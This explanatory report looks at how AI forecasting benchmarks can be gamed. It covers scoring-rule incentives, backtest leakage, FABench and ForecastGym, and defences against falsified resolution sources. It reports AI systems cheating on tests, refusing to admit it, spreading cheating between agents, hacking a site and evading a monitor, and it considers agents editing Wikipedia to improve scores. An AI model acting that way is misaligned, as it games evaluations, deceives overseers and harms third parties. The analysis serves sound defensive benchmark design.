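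Using settled questions doesn't remove all the danger. If the model can search the live web, it may learn to look up the answers. It may also learn to cheat on another task, such as coding, and then cheat at forecasting too. According to InternetUA, an August 2026 Anthropic study found that models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. Developers may also try several versions of a forecaster on a live benchmark and keep the one with the best score. If tampering produced that score, they would be selecting for tampering without knowing it.

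### How much to worry

The case for low concern is fairly good for now. Many forecasting systems can't write to anything, and most sources are hard for an agent to alter without breaking into a computer. The best models in Gray Swan's tests rarely cheated. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, newer Claude models took a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic has also added a monitor to its tests. According to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the monitor blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

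Anthropic finds it somewhat reassuring that the models in its four incidents never pursued goals beyond the task or tried to hide what they had done. This is less reassuring in forecasting, because an agent whose task is to get a good score could pursue that task by altering the resolution source. It could do so openly and still go unnoticed if nobody read its logs.

Reading the logs might not be enough either. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. Organisers also can't count on a model to answer honestly if they ask it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that AISI caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it.

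Agents can also get the idea of cheating from one another. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing an AI reviewer reject a teammate's cheat. A developer running a team of forecasting agents with shared notes would therefore need both to tell the agents that any tampering didn't count and to delete all record of it.

Even a very low rate of tampering could matter once many agents are forecasting. ForecastBench releases about 26 sets of questions a year, each with around 50 that depend on Wikipedia, or 1,300 in total. An agent with a browser that answered them all and tried to alter Wikipedia once in every 1,000 questions would make about one attempt a year, and 100 agents would make 130. Nobody has measured the actual rate. A researcher could do so safely by giving agents a private copy of Wikipedia, some forecasting questions and a working edit button.

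## Scoring rules for forecasters who can act on the outcome

The scoring formula partly determines whether an AI agent gains by changing a question's answer. The Brier score gives forecasters who can influence an event a reason to make it more certain before forecasting it. Researchers have proposed formulas that remove this incentive, but mostly for forecasters who change events rather than the records of them.

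### What a planned intervention is worth

Someone who honestly forecasts an event with probability p expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). If they first change the probability to q and then forecast q, they expect q(1 − q). The intervention therefore improves their expected score by

p(1 − p) − q(1 − q).

A forecaster who lowers the chance of an event from 30% to 10% before forecasting it accurately improves their expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.09, a gain of 0.12. The largest possible gain from acting before the forecast is 0.25, which comes from making a 50% event certain to happen or not happen. Changing the outcome after the forecast can gain up to 1 point.

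The formula also covers false edits, because q is the chance that the resolver will declare yes. Suppose the true answer has a 30% chance of being yes, and an edit that shows yes has a 90% chance of surviving until the resolver reads the page. The chance of a declared yes is then 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. A forecaster who reports 93% expects a score of 0.065, compared with 0.21 without the edit. Ten such edits in a 100-question contest would improve the average score by about 0.015, roughly the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 in the FutureSearch study.

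### Why every proper rule favours certainty

The reason is easier to see with a reward where higher scores are better, such as 1 − (f − o)². If a forecaster always reports 0.8, their expected reward rises in a straight line as the event's true probability goes from 0 to 1. Every other fixed report has its own straight line.

For any fixed report, the expected reward plotted against the event's probability is a straight line. Under a proper rule, the honest report has the highest expected reward at each probability, so an honest forecaster's expected reward follows the upper edge of these lines. That edge is convex, which means it curves upwards like a bowl, so its highest point is always at one end, where the probability is 0 or 1.

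An honest forecaster's expected Brier reward is 1 when the outcome is certain and falls to a minimum of 0.75 when the event has a 50% chance. A forecaster facing a 30% event can gain 0.12 by pushing its probability down to 10% or up to 90%, but would lose 0.03 by pushing it only to 60%. Other proper rules can give a certain yes a higher score than a certain no, but no strictly proper rule can give an uncertain event the highest expected score. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster with full control of a 50% event can gain 0.69 by making the outcome certain.

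### Scores against the crowd behave like bets

Someone who buys shares in an outcome at price p and then forces it to happen earns a profit of (1 − p)/p for each dollar staked. Returns are therefore highest on long shots, such as the Myrnohrad contract, where the possible return was 33,000%.

Some AI benchmarks create a similar preference by comparing forecasters with the market, as ForecastBench does on market questions. If the market price is m and a forecaster moves the true probability to q and reports q, their expected advantage over the market is (q − m)². This is largest when they force the outcome that was unlikely according to the market price.

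| Starting probability of the forced outcome | Gain in plain Brier score | Advantage over the market's Brier score | Profit per $1 bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | $1 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.64 | $4 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.90 | $19 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.98 | $99 |

Under the plain Brier score, a forecaster gains the same 0.05 by causing a 5% event as by preventing it, and preventing it is usually easier. A bettor or a forecaster competing against the market would much rather cause the event. The bettor can also multiply the profit by buying more shares, while a forecaster normally has only one forecast to score.

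Prizes can make a surprising outcome more appealing. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, simulated a five-question tournament in which a perfect forecaster faced 30 weaker rivals. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.46% of the time when reporting honestly and 17.3% of the time when distorting two forecasts. Distortion is normally a gamble because it worsens the average score. A forecaster who controls an event can depart from everyone else's forecasts without that gamble.

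Sempere and Lawsen also derive the formula q(1 − q), but use it to show that forecasters benefit from choosing easy questions. Someone with an average Brier score of 0.16 should skip any question with a probability between 20% and 80%, even if they know the probability exactly. An agent that can influence events could instead make a hard question easy.

Their paper doesn't analyse forecasters who change events or resolution sources. The closest cases are a forecaster who creates puppet accounts to make everyone else's average look worse, and fake polls that moved betting prices. After Delphi Analytica published a fake poll showing the singer Kid Rock ahead in Michigan's Senate race, shares in his opponent fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. Such a poll could also make a question about a polling average resolve incorrectly.

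Two proposed changes to forecasting contests would reduce the incentive to exaggerate forecasts. One is to award prizes by lottery, with more tickets for better scores, and the other is to use more questions. A lottery would still reward a forecaster for a false edit to a resolution source that improved their score, but using more questions would make each edit less valuable.

### Paying forecasters more when things go well

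A prediction market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and a company's internal market on a product launch might encourage sabotage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, looked for scoring rules that avoid creating such incentives. They assume that forecasters can affect the outcome and that the person paying them, the "principal", prefers some outcomes to others. A rule is "principal-aligned" if it never gives forecasters a reason to make things worse for the principal.

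A simple example adds a bonus of 1 to the Brier reward if no attack happens:

1 − (f − o)² + (1 − o),

where o is 1 if there is an attack. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty still pays best. An honest forecaster who thinks the chance of an attack is p expects 1 + (1 − p)², which falls steadily as an attack becomes more likely. Making a 50% attack certain would reduce their expected pay from 1.25 to 1. Without the bonus it would have risen from 0.75 to 1.

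Shi and colleagues characterise all the principal-aligned proper scoring rules and prove that, with n forecasters, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the principal on the order of n times as much as an ordinary one in the worst case. The comparison needs a minimum standard for how strongly a mechanism rewards honesty. In an erratum, they define that strength as how much a forecaster can lose by giving the same dummy answer whatever they believe.

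The bonus example suggests why the cost grows. An ordinary prediction market can limit each trader's pay to their improvement on the previous forecast, so the total payout doesn't grow with the number of traders. But a bonus for a good outcome has to go to everyone who might otherwise gain from a bad one. The original paper also extends the results to forecasters who don't know exactly what the principal wants or can take only certain actions.

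This approach works poorly against false edits, because the formula rewards the declared outcome, whether or not it is true. Suppose someone forecasts a 10% chance of an attack, an attack happens, and they get it recorded as no attack. The false record gains them 0.8 under the plain Brier reward and 1.8 with the bonus, so the rule removes the incentive to cause an attack but more than doubles the incentive to hide one.

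Workplace forecasts have the same weakness. In *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012), a manager predicts when a task will be finished, using information from the worker doing it. If the company scores both by squared error, a worker who could finish in eight days has a reason to wait until day ten, as predicted. The paper adds a reward for finishing early. Under one formula of this type, for tasks of up to 20 days, a worker who finishes two days early gains 40 points instead of losing four. But Bacon and colleagues assume that a worker can report a task complete only if it is. Otherwise, the worker could collect the reward by reporting a false completion date.

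An adviser can also influence the outcome just by recommending a decision. *Decision Scoring Rules*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, gives an example in which the best decision could lead to any of four equally likely outcomes, while a bad decision leads to one known outcome. An adviser paid by a version of the Brier score expects 0.25 for recommending the best decision and 1 for recommending the bad one. Oesterheld and Conitzer propose paying the adviser in shares of the decision-maker's project and forbidding bets against it. They prove that such a rule can reward the adviser for accurately reporting how well the project should do on average, but not for accurately reporting the probability of a particular outcome, which a forecasting benchmark needs.

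Benchmark organisers also have different preferences from Shi and colleagues' principal. The people running ForecastBench presumably don't care whether a chess player's rating rises, but they care whether the table is correct. A formula that uses only the forecast and the declared answer gives a forecast the same score whether a declared "yes" is true or false.

### Traders who vote on the answer

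Chakraborty and Das studied a market with two traders, Alice and Bob, who each have a private hint about the truth. Alice trades first, Bob may trade second, and then both vote 0 or 1. The market pays according to the average of their votes. If Bob hasn't traded, he votes according to his hint, but otherwise both vote for whatever earns them the most money.

When Bob is likely to trade, the two can collude without communicating. Suppose the market uses a quadratic rule, a relative of the Brier score, and the price starts at 0.5. Alice moves it to 0.25, Bob then moves it to 0, and both vote 0. Alice makes 75% of their combined profit and Bob makes 25%.

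Alice doesn't try to earn more by moving the price below 0.25, because Bob would then profit more from voting 1, which would make the average vote 0.5, and moving the price to 0.5. The market's final price of 0 perfectly forecasts the votes but provides no information about Bob's hint.

If Bob is likely to stay out of the market, Alice has to predict an honest vote, and her price usually reveals her own hint. However, Bob has to stay out most of the time. In one case with the quadratic rule, prices become informative only if there is more than about a 95% chance that he doesn't trade.

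Chakraborty and Das compare their model with Augur, a betting platform where "reporters" decide the answer by vote and can also bet. Polymarket's UMA votes are similar, though UMA has many voters and penalises those who vote against the majority.

The model is less useful for analyzing false edits on Wikipedia. Honest votes reduce the influence of a dishonest vote on an average, but a wiki page shows only the latest version. However many honest editors the page has, the resolver will read the false figure unless one of them corrects it first.

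### Forecasts that change the event

A forecast can also affect an event simply because people read it. A prediction of heavy traffic may persuade drivers to take another road, and a prediction that a bank will fail may start a run on it. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) defines an honest forecast as one that matches what the forecaster believes after accounting for the effect of publishing it.

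Suppose publishing a forecast f of a start-up's success attracts investors and makes the chance of success 0.64 + 0.2f. The honest forecast is 80%, because publishing it makes the chance exactly 80%, and its expected Brier score is 0.16. Publishing 90% raises the chance to only 82%, so that forecast is eight percentage points too high. Yet its expected score is 0.154, which is lower and therefore better, because the exaggeration makes success more certain.

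Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward dishonesty in this way. Under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, unless it is 0 or 100%. They also put limits on the error. When the best forecast lies between 0 and 100%, its gap from the true chance is at most

influence × slope ÷ curvature,

where influence is how much the chance moves when the forecast moves, and the other two terms describe the bowl-shaped reward curve at that forecast. In the start-up example this gives 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 2 = 0.08, exactly the gap between 90% and 82%. In the paper's simulations with a quadratic score, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

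The paper's bank-run example shows how harmful the incentive can be. A newspaper's AI publishes the chance of a run, and readers use it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts would be honest, meaning that they would match the chance of a run after publication: 10%, 60% and 90%. The 10% forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.09, where lower is better. But under the paper's formula for how readers react, the AI gets its best expected score, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the chance of a run 94.6%.

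For yes/no questions where the forecaster's influence is limited, Oesterheld and colleagues show that a suitable scoring rule can bring the best forecast as close to honesty as desired. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. One such rule for yes/no questions uses a reward curve proportional to e^(10p), which would cut the start-up error from eight points to at most two. But it rewards a correct, certain yes about 22,000 times as much as a correct, certain no, so a forecaster who could also edit the resolution source would have an enormous incentive to produce a yes.

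Changing how the forecaster learns may work better than changing the scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues find that some training methods lead to honest or nearly honest forecasts. One method is to retrain a model repeatedly on the outcomes that followed its last forecasts, treating those outcomes as fixed.

A forecaster that is perfectly honest in this sense could still tamper with a source. The agent that reports 93% and then makes its edit has correctly predicted the effect of its own plan. Most benchmark forecasts probably have little effect on the outcomes they predict. For example, forecasting the temperature in Abbeville doesn't change the weather there.

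### Conditional forecasts, rivals and audits

For some questions, no forecast stays correct once people act on it. Boeken and colleagues give a simplified example in which officials impose social distancing if a forecast puts the chance of many COVID-19 cases above 50%. Distancing then prevents the cases, while a forecast of 50% or lower leads to no distancing and many cases. The forecaster can avoid this problem by giving two forecasts, one with distancing and one without, because the officials' reaction then makes neither forecast wrong.

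An organiser could similarly ask what a Wikipedia table will show if nobody tampers with it, and annul the question if somebody does. But the organiser would have to detect the tampering. An agent with a bad forecast could also make an obvious false edit to get the question annulled.

Boeken and colleagues' other solution is to estimate the gap between the forecast and the true probability, instead of scoring the forecast against a single outcome. If an event could happen twice under identical conditions, with outcomes o₁ and o₂, then

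(f − o₁)(f − o₂)

would average (f − p)². An honest forecaster who knows the probability would expect a score of zero whatever it was, and would gain nothing by making the event more certain. Most forecasting questions concern events that happen only once, though. Someone who had already made a bad forecast could also still improve the score by falsifying both outcomes.

Competition can help when forecasters influence a decision only through their forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) considers a principal who asks what would happen under each possible decision and then chooses one. A single forecaster has a reason to steer the principal towards the most predictable decision. Hudson shows that this incentive disappears if several forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one forecaster's gain is another's loss. A more predictable decision is also easier for rivals to forecast,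 so steering the principal towards it gives nobody an advantage.

In a discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a commenter imagined a forecaster who secretly bribes the favourite in an election to drop out and then bets on the other candidate. Someone replying agreed that forecasters who can act may make their own forecasts more accurate, but noted that a predictive model can only make predictions by default. That is less reassuring for an agent with a browser, which can do more than predict. A zero-sum contest may make a secret edit to the resolution source more valuable, because rivals who don't know about it will lose points.

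An audit examines the forecaster's actions, so it can distinguish a false yes resolution from a true one. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to a model of forecasts that influence the world and finds a simple class of scoring rules that removes the incentive to manipulate. Chan's model is about influence through the forecast itself, but an organiser could also audit edits to resolution sources.

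The penalty would have to be large if audits caught few edits. If an organiser catches one edit in ten, deterring a forecaster who gains 0.25 from each edit takes a penalty of more than 2.5. For a 5% long shot scored against the market, the penalty would have to exceed 9. The worst possible Brier score on a question is 1, so the organiser would need a stronger sanction than a bad score, such as disqualification or the loss of a prize. Wikipedia's page histories make audits of edits fairly practical, although an organiser still has to connect an anonymous account with a forecaster. There is no similar record of who has tampered with a thermometer.

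## Benchmarks built from past events and stored web pages

An organiser who doesn't want to rely on audits and penalties can run a backtest, in which the agent forecasts events that are already settled and can read only material published beforehand. The organiser already has the answers, so nothing the agent does can change them. Results also arrive within hours rather than months.

The main danger is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the agent. The agent then gets credit for predicting the outcome even though it only looked it up or remembered it.

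### How answers leak into a backtest

In mid-2025, Paleka and colleagues warned that search engines' date filters don't reliably keep out later information, because people update old pages. They limited one search to January–September 2024 and still found a page, dated January 14, that mentioned the Nobel Peace Prize announced that October. Search ranking may also leak information. When they searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, US politics featured prominently, although the date became politically notable only in 2021. Some of these pages may really be old but rank higher now because of what happened later.

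Training data can leak answers too. GPT-4o had an official training cutoff of October 2023, and it first responded that it had no information about a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that November. When the researchers told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date. They acknowledge that the answer could have been a guess, because newspapers had reported in October that the meeting was planned.

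The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Someone running a backtest in 2025 might use an old question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so the question could be settled by 2025 only if the answer was no. Paleka and colleagues found that a forecaster could answer at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset and 10% in another this way. Questions written from news reports have a similar flaw. Few people would ask whether someone will find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit unless it had already happened. A small language model from 2021, trained on such questions but given no news, correctly answered over 80% of the yes/no questions.

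The search examples were hand-picked, but *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the problem is across about 390 settled Metaculus questions. Date-filtered searches returned at least one page that directly revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. Some pages gave strong hints by omission, such as a timeline of US–Iranian conflict up to 2025 that listed no war.

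An OpenAI model forecast 93 questions for which Google had returned a page revealing the answer. Its Brier score was 0.24 with clean pages and 0.11 with pages that contained strong leaks. The average improvement across all questions would be smaller, because the researchers chose these 93 for their leaks.

A partial leak can help almost as much as a complete one. Suppose a forecaster would honestly have given 0.4 to an event that happened, for a Brier score of 0.36. If leaked information moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, the score falls to 0.09. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give the general formula. If a leak moves a forecast a fraction w of the way to the outcome, it removes

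w(2 − w)

of the honest error, which is 75% when w is one half.

### FABench: 287 questions dated July 1, 2026

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, October 2026) introduced FABench, a backtest. Its first release has 287 questions, all asked as of July 1, on subjects from company earnings to the weather. AI agents wrote 254 of them, and the other 33 came from Polymarket.

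For regular announcements, an agent finds a future announcement in a calendar published before July 1. A template turns it into a question, and a fixed rule sets the threshold so that no one can choose one to suit the outcome. One question asks whether the first estimate of British economic growth in the second quarter would exceed the 0.6% first published for the previous quarter. For one-off events, the agent searches earlier news. The benchmark's first release didn't always follow this procedure, and the agents wrote some questions when the outcomes were already visible online.

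FABench also has a version of the Queen Elizabeth problem. Wang and colleagues kept only questions settled by mid-September, although some deadlines ran to the end of the year. One of their examples is whether OpenAI would release GPT-6 by September 30. A no could not have been confirmed by mid-September, so the question could enter the set only if the answer was yes. Nobody told the agents about this rule, but it favours any model that leans towards yes. Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

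The agents can search about 20 million news pages that the web archive Common Crawl captured before July 1, and 684 Wikipedia articles in their last version before that date. The search tool ranks results by keywords, using only the text of those pages and articles, so later events can't affect the order.

The agents can also search the live web, but an AI reviewer first checks whether each page's text could have been public before July 1. If the page contains later information or its timing is unclear, the agent doesn't get it. The reviewer withheld 16% of about 302,600 pages for containing later information. When Wang and colleagues repeated the review of 3,087 pages with more reasoning, they found later information in only 14 that had passed.

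The reviewer doesn't receive the question or its answer, but *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that receives both. According to Wang and colleagues, this filter removed a legitimate forecast of award nominations because the forecast matched the outcome. Removing correct forecasts makes the test harder than real forecasting.

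Wang and colleagues gave eight models up to 100 searches and page reads per question. These are their scores on the Brier Index, where higher is better and always answering 50% earns 50:

| Model | No search | Archive only | Archive and screened web |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.3 | 57.6 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 53.8 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 53.5 | 56.5 | 57.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 | 57.5 |
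| Kimi K3 | 51.4 | 56.4 | 57.2 |
| GLM 5.3 | 53.2 | 55.8 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.4 | 54.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 50.3 | 50.5 | 51.8 |

The archive alone accounted for about four-fifths of the improvement from searching. It contains no later pages, so most of the improvement can't have come from leaks in search results. But on about a quarter of the questions, the models did worse on average than a constant forecast of 50%, with or without search. They gave Disney's live-action *Moana* a 72 to 99% chance of earning more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It earned $43.1 million, less than every published forecast.

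Leakage through training is harder to rule out. Developers have stated training cutoffs for only three of the eight models, all before July 1. Wang and colleagues argue that none of the models appears to have learned the outcomes in training, because none scored much above 55 without search. Those scores rule out widespread memorisation, but a model could still have memorised a few answers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest without search and has the latest stated cutoff, June 2026. About nine memorised answers would account for its lead over GPT-6 Astra, though it may instead have been better at forecasting or had more recent background knowledge.

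### What an agent in FABench can still change

An agent taking the test can't cause a false answer in any of the three ways, because the event is over, the organisers have copied the record, and the resolver has finished. For the questions written by agents, FABench uses the official first release, so later revisions don't count, unlike on ForecastBench.

If someone had altered an official figure before its release, FABench would use the altered figure as the correct answer. Its 33 Polymarket questions use Polymarket's own answers, so a bad UMA vote would also give FABench a wrong answer.

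The screened web search also creates a new vulnerability, because someone could publish a page today, date it June 2026 and include a "prediction" that matches what happened. The reviewer checks whether the text fits the date, but is instructed that a fit doesn't prove the page was online then. The archive isn't vulnerable to this backdating because Common Crawl saved its pages before July 1.

Agents could also target the answer key. Wang and colleagues are publishing FABench's questions and answers on Hugging Face, the site that OpenAI agents hacked in July. In the published runs, agents could use only FABench's own search and reading tools, but anyone who reruns the test with an ordinary browser would have to block access to the key.

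### ForecastGym: saving the evidence before the outcome

*ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026), released in November, starts with questions that are still open. In mid-September, a program selected 150 Kalshi and Polymarket questions due to close within 14 days. Every two days, it sent the same initial searches to four commercial search services and stored the results, about 131,500 in all. After the markets settled, AI models read the stored results in order and made a forecast at each stage.

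Everything the models read was therefore available before the outcome, even if a page carried the wrong date. The stored results also preserve how each service ranked pages at the time. To prevent leakage through training, Tao and colleagues ranked only models released before the questions were collected. Paleka and colleagues had pointed out that a release date is a firmer limit than a stated training cutoff.

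The team also tested what would have happened without the stored results. They took 60 settled questions and repeated two of the searches for each with the services' date filters on:

| Results given to Gemini 3.8 Flash | Questions whose results all but gave the answer | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Tavily, stored while the question was open | 10% | 0.224 |
| Tavily, searched later with a date filter | 60% | 0.137 |
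| Exa, searched later with a date filter | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, searched later with a date filter | 43% | 0.194 |

The 10% in the first row is mostly false alarms and answers that were already public. The later searches would have made Gemini look like an outstanding forecaster. On the stored evidence for all 144 scored questions, the four ranked models had final Brier scores of 0.217 to 0.244, while the market scored 0.176.

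Switching the search service changed Gemini's score by up to 0.043, more than the 0.027 gap between the highest- and lowest-ranked models. Part of the difference in score between two agents on a live leaderboard may therefore come from their search tools.

An agent tested on ForecastGym makes its forecasts after the markets settle, so it can't affect the answers, and no one else can alter an answer to match a forecast that doesn't exist yet. A developer could run its model on the markets while they are open, guess what the model would later forecast, and interfere to make those forecasts correct, but this would be an indirect way to raise its score slightly.

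Bettors can still use all three routes while the questions are open. ForecastGym takes its answers from Kalshi and Polymarket and leaves out disputed ones. This rule would have excluded the Ukraine minerals market but kept the Paris temperature contracts, unless someone had disputed them. In a live contest, someone could dispute a question to erase a bad forecast, but ForecastGym removes disputed questions before the models make any forecasts. A fake poll or article planted by a bettor could also end up in the stored evidence, where every model tested later would read it.

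### The price of a closed test

Neither design costs much to run. Tao and colleagues spent about $130 on searches, and FABench's page reviews cost about $1,200. The larger drawback of both designs is that they limit what the tests can measure.

A backtest needs events that happened after the model's training data ends but before the test. Developers have been shortening the time between a model's cutoff and its release, which leaves fewer such events and pushes backtests towards short-range questions. Half of FABench's questions had deadlines within 62 days, and all of ForecastGym's closed within two weeks, while ForecastBench has questions about dates up to ten years away. Newer training data also makes question sets obsolete, so FABench will need new questions once developers train models on news from after July 2026.

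Stored evidence also limits how an agent can investigate. FABench's archive has only English-language news and selected Wikipedia articles, so it lacks many pages from companies and regulators. ForecastGym's models can't run their own web searches, because another model planned the searches in advance.

Choosing questions that an archive covers well can make a test too easy. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) replays Polymarket questions using a fixed collection of Reddit posts. According to Wang and colleagues, it keeps only markets where posts from before the close strongly supported the side that won. This excludes questions where the posts pointed to the wrong outcome, which real forecasters also have to answer.

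### Learning from disagreement between live tests and backtests

The answer to a live test is hard to leak because the outcome doesn't exist yet, but people and agents have time to tamper with it. A backtest protects the answer from tampering by the agent, but the agent may learn the answer before it makes its forecast. An organiser who runs both kinds of test can use each to check the other.

Backtest scores sometimes agree with live scores. Chai and colleagues report a correlation of 0.92 between scores in their backtest and live scores on FutureX, but their 11 data points came from only five systems and one week of live questions. *FinForesight* (2026) says it is still unclear how well backtests agree with live results in financial forecasting.

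Benchmarks can disagree for reasons other than leakage. FABench's leading agents roughly matched Polymarket's prices on 54 questions, while every model on ForecastGym trailed the market. Leakage might explain some of this difference, but FABench's agents also chose their own searches, and most of the models were different. In addition, half of the 33 markets FABench took from Polymarket attracted less than about $10,400 in trading, and thinly traded markets may be easier to match.

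A backtest's scores aren't enough to show leakage. A common check is whether a model does better on events before its training cutoff than on events after it, but models also have better background knowledge of times near their cutoff. Zhang and Stadie split questions that had all been settled after the models' cutoffs into earlier and later halves, and four of five leading models still did better on the earlier half. A fair comparison therefore needs the same questions or a closely matched reference.

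Live forecasts saved by ForecastBench then served as a clean reference. GPT-5.5's backtest advantage over two related OpenAI models was 0.078 Brier points larger just before GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff than just after it. This suggests leakage, but the estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff and holds only if OpenAI's stated date is right to within about a month.

The same approach could help find tampering. An organiser could store search results, as ForecastGym does, while an agent with a browser forecasts live questions. Later, copies of the same model could forecast from the stored results without access to the web. Suppose the live agent gave a probability of 0.9, the copies gave 0.2, and the declared answer was yes. The live agent's Brier score is 0.01 and the copies' is 0.64. The agent may have found evidence that the stored results lacked, or it may have changed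 the answer. Its logs and the source's edit history could show which.

Average scores would be much less useful for detecting falsified answers. Suppose the gap between live and replayed scores typically varies by 0.3 from question to question. With 500 questions, the average gap has a random error of about 0.013, so a leak as large as GPT-5.5's would stand out. But if an agent falsified one answer in 100 and gained 0.8 each time, the average would move by only 0.008. The organiser would need about 5,600 questions for that shift to be twice the random error. It would be quicker to examine the individual questions with the largest gaps, starting with those settled by pages that the agent could have edited.

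## What the cases share and which designs resist manipulation

The organiser of a live test can't save the answers in advance, so the way the question is written and settled has to provide the protection. The cases so far give an idea of what it has to withstand:

| Source | Who could alter it | Route | How long the false value lasted | Who noticed | Was the result reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
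| Wikipedia chess table | Almost anyone | Changing the record (feared) | No known case | – | – |
| Vote on the Ukraine minerals deal | Holders of UMA tokens | Swaying the resolver (alleged) | The answer still stands | Bettors | No |
| ISW map of Myrnohrad | Staff with access to the map | Changing the record | About a day at most | Bettors and ISW | Map yes, payout no |
| Report of the Beit Shemesh missile | The reporter, under threat | Changing the record and swaying the resolver (both attempted) | The article never changed | The reporter | Nothing to reverse |
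| Paris thermometer | Anyone who could reach the sensor | Changing the record (suspected) | Minutes, but it set the day's high | Weather enthusiasts, traders and a meteorologist | No |
| Five-minute Bitcoin price | Traders with roughly $290,000 | Changing the event | About ten seconds | Academics, months later | No sign of it |
| Chatbot Arena ranking | Voters and AI developers | Changing the record (simulated) | No confirmed case | – | – |
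| Philadelphia police tip form | Any visitor, including an AI agent | False entry, with no forecast at stake | 81 days before the police heard | Anthropic | A spam filter had stopped it |

Polymarket let its payouts stand even when the evidence against them was strong. A benchmark, by contrast, can recalculate its scores years later, but someone has to notice the error first. In Paris, several people had their own reasons to watch the thermometer. Insurance Journal reports that users of a French weather forum flagged the readings, and that Ruben Hallali, whose company certifies insurance policies that depend on that station, reported them to Météo-France. An obscure table of chess ratings may have nobody with a similar reason to check it.

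Gamblers were using some of these methods a century ago. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather* (2026) describes betting on the temperatures that the US Weather Bureau supplied to newspapers. In the 1920s, gamblers in St. Louis and other cities offered officials up to $1,000 to falsify the figures. Some tampered with the reports while messenger boys carried them to newspaper offices. The Bureau asked newspapers to refuse any report with erasures, but its chief would not withhold temperatures from the public just because people bet on them.

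### Waiting, and fixing the version that counts

Waiting a day to read the map would probably have prevented the Myrnohrad payout, because the false mark was gone by the next morning. Some Polymarket questions already include a wait. According to PolymarketGuide, a market on large earthquakes stays open for 24 hours after a qualifying quake appears on the US Geological Survey's list, in case the agency revises the magnitude. The market then resolves using the latest figure.

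The same guide says that an answer can stand if the evidence supported it when someone proposed it, even if contrary evidence appears later. The wait therefore has to come before anyone can propose an answer.

Voters on weather markets wait only for the next day's first reading before they settle the market. In Paris, that reading came within hours of each temperature jump, and a false high stays in the log unless the weather service removes it. Polymarket switched sensors four days after the second jump, so waiting a week might have prevented the payout on that jump if the rules had also let the resolver reject suspect data.

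Waiting would not have helped with the Bitcoin contracts, because traders had actually moved the price. At Beit Shemesh, waiting gave gamblers more time to threaten Fabian and raise the stakes. A day's delay would matter little to ForecastBench, whose shortest questions run for a week, but it would make a new contract every five minutes much less appealing.

An organiser can also specify which version of a page counts. Every saved version of a Wikipedia page has a permanent address, so if a benchmark records that address, anyone can check the answer and see which account supplied the figure. But a program can still pick a version with a false figure, and recording that version would then preserve the error.

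The Institute for the Study of War's new notes offer more protection because its staff decide when the day's map is final. The Myrnohrad edit would not have counted, since the Institute says it was never part of its authorised assessment. In Paris, locking in a version would have preserved the false reading. Locking in a version takes almost no work, but it excludes honest corrections made later, which can cause problems, as Kalshi's decision to stick with the first Oscars viewing figures shows.

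### A second source

An independent second source would have been the most effective of these defences against false records. Comparing Charles de Gaulle's readings with those of neighbouring weather stations would have exposed the April 15 jump, and probably the earlier one too. At Myrnohrad, the resolver could have checked DeepStateMap, the rival Ukrainian map.

Polymarket's rules named DeepStateMap only as a fallback. A fallback helps if the primary source's website goes down, but not if its map is working normally and shows a false mark.

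The newer Paris contracts still rely on one station. A contract that ended in July 2026 required highs of at least 35°C at Le Bourget on three consecutive days, according to the rules reproduced by Orrery. Faking three hot days is harder than faking one, but if two days were hot enough and the third fell slightly short, someone would only need to warm the sensor once.

The rule for combining sources also affects how easily a question can be manipulated. If a yes requires two sources to agree, someone who wants a no has to falsify only one of them. With three sources and a majority rule, they have to falsify two, whichever answer they want. When only two sources exist, it is safer to send disagreements to a person than to treat them as a no. Some disagreements will be honest, as the one over Kupiansk may have been.

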